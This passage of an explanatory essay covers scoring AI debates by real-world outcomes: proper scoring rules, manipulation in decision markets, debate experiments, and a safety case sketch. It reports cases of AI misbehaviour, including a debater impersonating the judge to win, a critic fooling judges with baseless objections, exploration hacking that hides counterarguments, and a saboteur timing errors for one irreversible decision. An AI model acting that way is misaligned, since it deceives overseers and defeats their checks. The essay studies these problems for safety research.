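If the council keeps the charge, Alice's penalty is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and Bob's is 0.49. If the council scraps it, the penalties are reversed.

Suppose Alice believes 70% but considers saying something else. If she says r, her expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − r)² + 0.3 × r² = 0.21 + (r − 0.7)²

which is smallest when r is 0.7.

| Alice's forecast | Penalty if the council keeps the charge | Penalty if it scraps the charge | Expected penalty if she believes 70% |
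|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

*Timely Information from Prediction Markets* (2020) gives the general definition. Let S(p, Y) be the reward for forecasting p when the outcome is Y. The rule is proper if, for every belief b and every forecast p,

expected S(b, Y) ≥ expected S(p, Y)

where the forecaster works out both averages using b. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when p = b. The Brier score is strictly proper once a minus sign turns the penalty into a reward. So is the logarithmic rule in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011), which pays according to the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It has no upper limit on the penalty for calling something impossible that then happens.

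Some natural scoring rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the distance between the forecast and the outcome, Alice would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% and only 0.30 by saying 100%, so she would exaggerate.

Naming a winner, as debates usually do, can also reward a debater for misstating her belief. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 70% chance that the council will keep the charge, Bob says 80%, and the prize goes to whoever comes closer to the outcome. If Alice says 70%, she wins only if the council scraps the charge, which she thinks has a 30% chance. If she says 81%, she wins if the council keeps it, which raises her expected chance of winning to 70%.

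Scoring each debater by the opponent's penalty minus their own fixes this and keeps the game zero-sum. Alice can't change Bob's penalty by altering her own forecast, so she does best to report it honestly. But if Bob can revise his forecast after hearing her arguments, she gains by misleading him.

A market scoring rule keeps one public forecast, and anyone who changes it gains the amount by which the change improves its score, or loses the amount by which the change worsens it. If Alice moves the forecast from 50% to 70% and the council keeps the charge, she earns 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. If Bob then moves it to 60%, he loses 0.07. Honest reporting is the best strategy if each person reports only once and expects the others to be rational. Someone who can report again might first give a misleading forecast, let others follow it, and then profit by correcting it.

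These rules reward honesty about a single event, but one event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose charges like this one survive 70% of the time. If Bob always says 30%, Alice would need about 15 such events to have a 95% chance of a better total score than his. If he always says 65%, she would need about 900.

A scoring rule also can't supply missing evidence. If Alice can't tell the bus world from the moped world and considers them equally likely, her best forecast is 50%, and her penalty will be 0.25 in both. But the rule removes any reason to feign certainty, as she might have done to impress a judge.

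### Waiting for the result

The council has to vote now, but the first score won't be available for two years. The delay is a bigger problem for training, because a system learns from many thousands of debates.

Developers can speed this up by asking about past events, giving the debaters only documents from before each event and scoring them against what happened. They have to choose the events carefully, because a model trained on later news may reproduce the result instead of predicting it. Elections and football matches supply plenty of test cases, but a policy like a congestion charge supplies few because very few cities have introduced one.

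Developers could also train systems on questions that resolve quickly, such as how many people will take the bus next month. But the skill might not carry over to longer forecasts. Next month's ridership will look much like this month's, so a system can do well by assuming that people keep their habits. That assumption is less reliable over ten years, because people move house and buy mopeds. A system might also detect that nobody will ever score its forecast for 2046, in which case training on next month's ridership gives it no direct incentive to forecast 2046 honestly.

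A long-term claim can have parts that can be checked early. Alice might argue that the charge will raise bus use by 10% within three months, and that this will lead to fewer injuries within two years. Ticket sales would settle the first part after three months, but the council would still need the judge's opinion on the second.

### Advisers who steer the choice

Councils ask for forecasts to help them choose between options, and they see the result of only the option they choose. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) points out that an ordinary proper scoring rule does not ensure honest forecasts in this situation.

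Suppose the council will either introduce the charge or paint new road markings, and Alice is its only adviser. She believes injuries have a 60% chance of falling if the council introduces the charge and a 5% chance if it paints the markings. The council picks whichever option has the higher forecast, which is the MAX rule in *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021).

| Alice's forecast for the charge | Her forecast for the markings | The council's choice | Her expected Brier penalty |
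|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 5% (honest) | The charge | 0.24 |
| 4% (a lie) | 5% (honest) | The markings | 0.0475 |

Alice is not penalized for lying about the charge, because nobody will find out what the charge would have done. She scores better because she can be almost certain that the markings will fail. The council ends up with a 5% chance of success instead of the 60% it could have had.

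Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that experts can gain from manipulation of this kind. They studied decision markets, where people bet on what would happen under each option and the decision-maker uses the prices to choose. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that bets on the rejected options are voided, so anyone who distorted those prices loses no money by doing so.

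Bob could object to Alice's 4%, but the judge would have to decide whom to believe about an option the council may never choose. Scoring each debater by the other's penalty minus their own also helps, since Alice gains nothing from an easy question if Bob finds it equally easy. But her expected gain is the square of Bob's error, so she would still prefer the council to choose the option Bob understands least.

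Chen, Kash and colleagues show that a forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest only if the decision-maker gives every option some chance of being chosen. The council could choose the option with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time, and divide Alice's penalty by the probability of the option it chose. Her expected penalty is then the sum of the expected penalties for her two forecasts, as if the council were going to try both options. That sum is 0.24 + 0.0475 = 0.2875 if she is honest and about 0.60 if she tells the lie.

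This works only if the council acts on the lottery's result. One time in 20, it must paint the road markings even though it expects them to fail. It could reduce that to one time in 1,000, but it would then have to multiply the penalty by 1,000 whenever the lottery selected the markings. A council might accept this for road markings, but it couldn't reasonably take a one in 1,000 chance of demolishing a hospital to keep its advisers honest.

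*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) proposes mechanisms that avoid the lottery by using proxies in place of observed outcomes. The decision-maker can then always take the option that looks best, but the forecasts are only as good as the proxies.

Chen, Kash and colleagues also consider asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of probabilities. In a simple version, the council pays Alice if injuries fall. She then gains by recommending the charge, although the council won't learn how confident she is. This scheme is hard to combine with debate, because in a zero-sum game Bob would be paid if injuries rose, so he would gain by persuading the council to reject its best option.

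### The argument from scientific progress

In 2026, alignment researchers discussed an argument from science for scoring debates by outcomes. Scientists keep discovering truths that nobody knew, and people want very capable AI systems to do the same. Scientists do this partly by running experiments and building things that either work or don't. A correct idea passes these tests even if every expert rejected it.

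On this view, debate resembles peer review, since both reward convincing a judge. Peer review works fairly well in mathematics, where other mathematicians can check a proof. In some fields, though, researchers learned to produce publishable findings that others couldn't reproduce. A debater under pressure to win might likewise learn to argue convincingly for claims that turn out to be false.

Outcomes alone can't explain how people make progress, because mathematicians and philosophers do so without experiments. Outcomes also don't reward people for sharing what they find, and a company that makes a valuable discovery may keep it secret. Markets do more to reward sharing. An inventor who persuades investors gets money before the product exists, but the investors lose money if the idea turns out to be bad, so they have reason to scrutinize the inventor's argument. An AI version would train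 one system to forecast results and reward another for arguments that improve the forecasts.

Testing only some claims might be enough. If debaters and judges never see a result, they could end up rewarding one another for a shared mistake. Regularly testing a few claims might prevent this, provided the debaters couldn't tell which ones would be tested. Nobody seems to have shown that this would work, and it offers little help with philosophical questions, which may have no outcome to check.

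### Experiments with an answer key

Most experiments on debate use questions with known answers, so that researchers can tell whether the judge was right. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used questions about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. When people did the arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. When AI systems did the arguing, there was no clear difference (78% after debate and 80% after consultancy). The AI systems quoted less useful evidence than people did and were worse at arguing for wrong answers.

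Stronger models have since done better. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model solve a problem and a copy of it agree or disagree with the solution, while a weaker model judged. The researchers checked solutions against test cases for 976 coding problems and against hidden solutions for 120 visual logic puzzles. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy in three of five pairs of models and made no difference in the other two. When the researchers later added competition mathematics, debate beat consultancy in two of three pairs.

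Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the pairs where it didn't help, the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of checking them. Letting the debaters reply to each other had no measurable benefit. In these tasks, a critic can often point to an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through it. A critic who predicts that drivers will buy mopeds can't give the judge anything comparable to check.

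Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied what happens when debaters try harder to win. For each of 28 questions, they generated 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of every solution and 20 replies to every criticism, at a cost of about $500 per question. They then estimated the effect of choosing whichever of several solutions a weak judge scored highest, which imitates training without changing the model. They used tests, puzzle solutions and the proof checker Lean to determine the truth.

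On coding problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best made the model win more often but answer correctly less often. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the most damaging criticisms instead of ordinary ones made no measurable difference, so the benefit came from having a critic at all. With only 28 questions, however, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit from a stronger critic. On Lean proofs, a round of replies lowered accuracy, and giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

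In the Google DeepMind experiment with competition mathematics, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that Alice's best accuracy was 72.6% when she trained against a judge alone, 74.7% with Bob as a critic, and 77.3% when she trained on the answer key. Without Bob, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, in about 90% of her solutions less than a third of the way through training and in nearly all of them later. Debate also kept her close to her best accuracy as training continued, which matters when nobody has an answer key to show when to stop.

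The same experiment suggests two problems with using the truth as a reward. Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the verdict that matched the answer key. He could learn to recognise wrong solutions, but he learned to persuade the judge only slowly, so even a perfectly informed Bob may need a judge who responds to his arguments. When Alice trained directly on the answer key, the gap between her reward on the training problems and her reward on new problems was larger than when she trained with a judge. A system that trains on a small set of past policies could have the same weakness.

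Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to fool the judge with baseless objections. In both experiments, the researchers relied on an answer key to discover such tricks. Kenton and colleagues expect that judges may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when there is no answer key.

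Carro and colleagues tested debates about true and false statements they had written themselves. Judging the same debates, GPT-5.2 became more accurate, rising from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could have been chance. When groups of human judges voted, with some votes counting for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In panels made up of copies of one AI model, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, so a panel's agreement may be poor evidence when nobody can check the answer.

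### Expert verdicts and forecasts that came due

Questions about public health are closer to the city's. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half of them held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. The correct answers came from experts who had checked each claim against scientific papers.

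Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 sessions with a single adviser. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only about half the time when the adviser argued for a false one. Debate's advantage was 15.2 percentage points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics, though the difference for sceptics could be chance.

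Rahman and colleagues also calculated Brier scores from the judges' confidence. The average was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, so people were far too confident in their answers even after a debate. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

Expert labels are a good test of whether debate brings people closer to what scientists have found, but they can't reveal a mistake that the experts share. Rahman and colleagues also removed claims whose truth depended heavily on when someone asked, which would exclude many forecasts.

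A few experiments have scored debates against later events. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) collected 375 resolved yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents from before the result. Three copies of a language model discussed each question without a judge, and a formula combined their forecasts.

| Method | Brier score (lower is better) | Forecasts on the right side of 50% |
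|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 0.201 | 66.7% |
| Ordinary debate, everyone has the same documents | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| Different documents, no discussion | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Different documents, discussion of numbers only | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| Different documents, discussion with reasons | 0.178 | 77.9% |

Ordinary debate picked the right side more often than a single model did, but its Brier score was no better, which suggests it was too confident when it was wrong. The score improved when each copy of the model had some documents the others lacked and could explain what it had learned from them. This fits the two-worlds proof, since debate can only spread information that a debater already has. A third round of discussion made the forecasts worse, apparently because the copies moved towards a consensus.

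*Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) replaces the judge with a fixed formula. Language models write arguments for and against a claim about a future event and give each argument a strength between 0 and 1, which the formula uses to score the claim. For example, a claim that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.8 if it has one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and one opposing argument of strength 0.2. On two sets of forecasting questions, combining arguments from several models could improve accuracy, especially with three models. The formula takes the strengths as given, so a model that overrates a bad argument will still distort the score.

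In *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022), people re-enacted four old forecasting debates on a platform that required their forecasts to be consistent with their arguments. Their Brier scores were better than the original forecasters' in three of the four, but four debates are too few to prove much.

Nobody seems to have published the experiment most relevant to the city's question. In it, two AI systems would debate what a proposed action would do, a judge would choose, somebody would carry out the action, and researchers would score the debaters by the result. The forecasting experiments had no judge whom a debater could learn to fool, and their forecasts didn't determine what happened next.

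### When one mistake is too many

Suppose training works well and the debaters are right 99.9% of the time. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the remaining mistakes can do. UK AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, builds Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch around this question. To show that an AI research assistant is safe, its developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
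2. When they play that well, the system is wrong in at most a small fraction ε of cases.
3. The error rate stays below ε while the system is in use.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome with so few errors.

A reward that has stopped rising isn't enough to support the first claim, because a system might avoid trying certain winning arguments, so that training never reinforces them. This is called exploration hacking, and a model might do it to keep people from hearing a counterargument. UK AISI therefore asks for exploration guarantees, meaning evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to sample many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward remains to be found, but nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee.

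The third claim relies on training that continues for as long as people use the system. Debates keep testing its answers and actions, and regular retraining corrects new mistakes. If the system began to behave differently after its release, the same training would still push it towards honesty.

The fourth claim requires a low-stakes setting, which Paul Christiano defines as one where a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. The total harm the system could do before its next retraining must be small compared with everything at stake. In the sketch, the assistant works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper. A separate copy of the assistant checks the paper in several debates. People use the paper only if it passes all of them, and the developers then reset the data centre.

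Suppose the assistant takes 1,000 actions in a run, its error rate ε is 0.1%, and sabotaging the research would take ten bad actions. The expected number of errors is one, and if errors happen independently, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If a single bad action were enough to sabotage the research, the chance would be 63%. A system that deliberately combined its errors could succeed more often than independent errors would, so the sketch treats every error as the work of a skilled saboteur and tries to prevent different runs from coordinating.

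The safety case therefore doesn't cover irreversible decisions. The fourth claim fails for them because a single error can cause serious harm, and the third fails because retraining corrects a mistake only after it has happened. A system with harmful goals could behave well through thousands of minor decisions, then cause harm in one that mattered. Scoring debates by outcomes has the same weakness, since the bad score would arrive after the damage.

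UK AISI has some ideas for extending the approach but is far from confident in them. Developers could apply debate and retraining to proposed actions before the system carries any of them out. People might also make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, in which case the remaining errors would tend to be minor. Neither would help if the evidence available beforehand favored the wrong action.

A congestion charge lies somewhere in between. If injuries rise in the first year, the council can withdraw the charge and retrain its advisers on the result, but this won't undo the injuries. If Alice instead persuades the council to close its tramway and sell the land, giving her a poor score ten years later won't restore the tramway.
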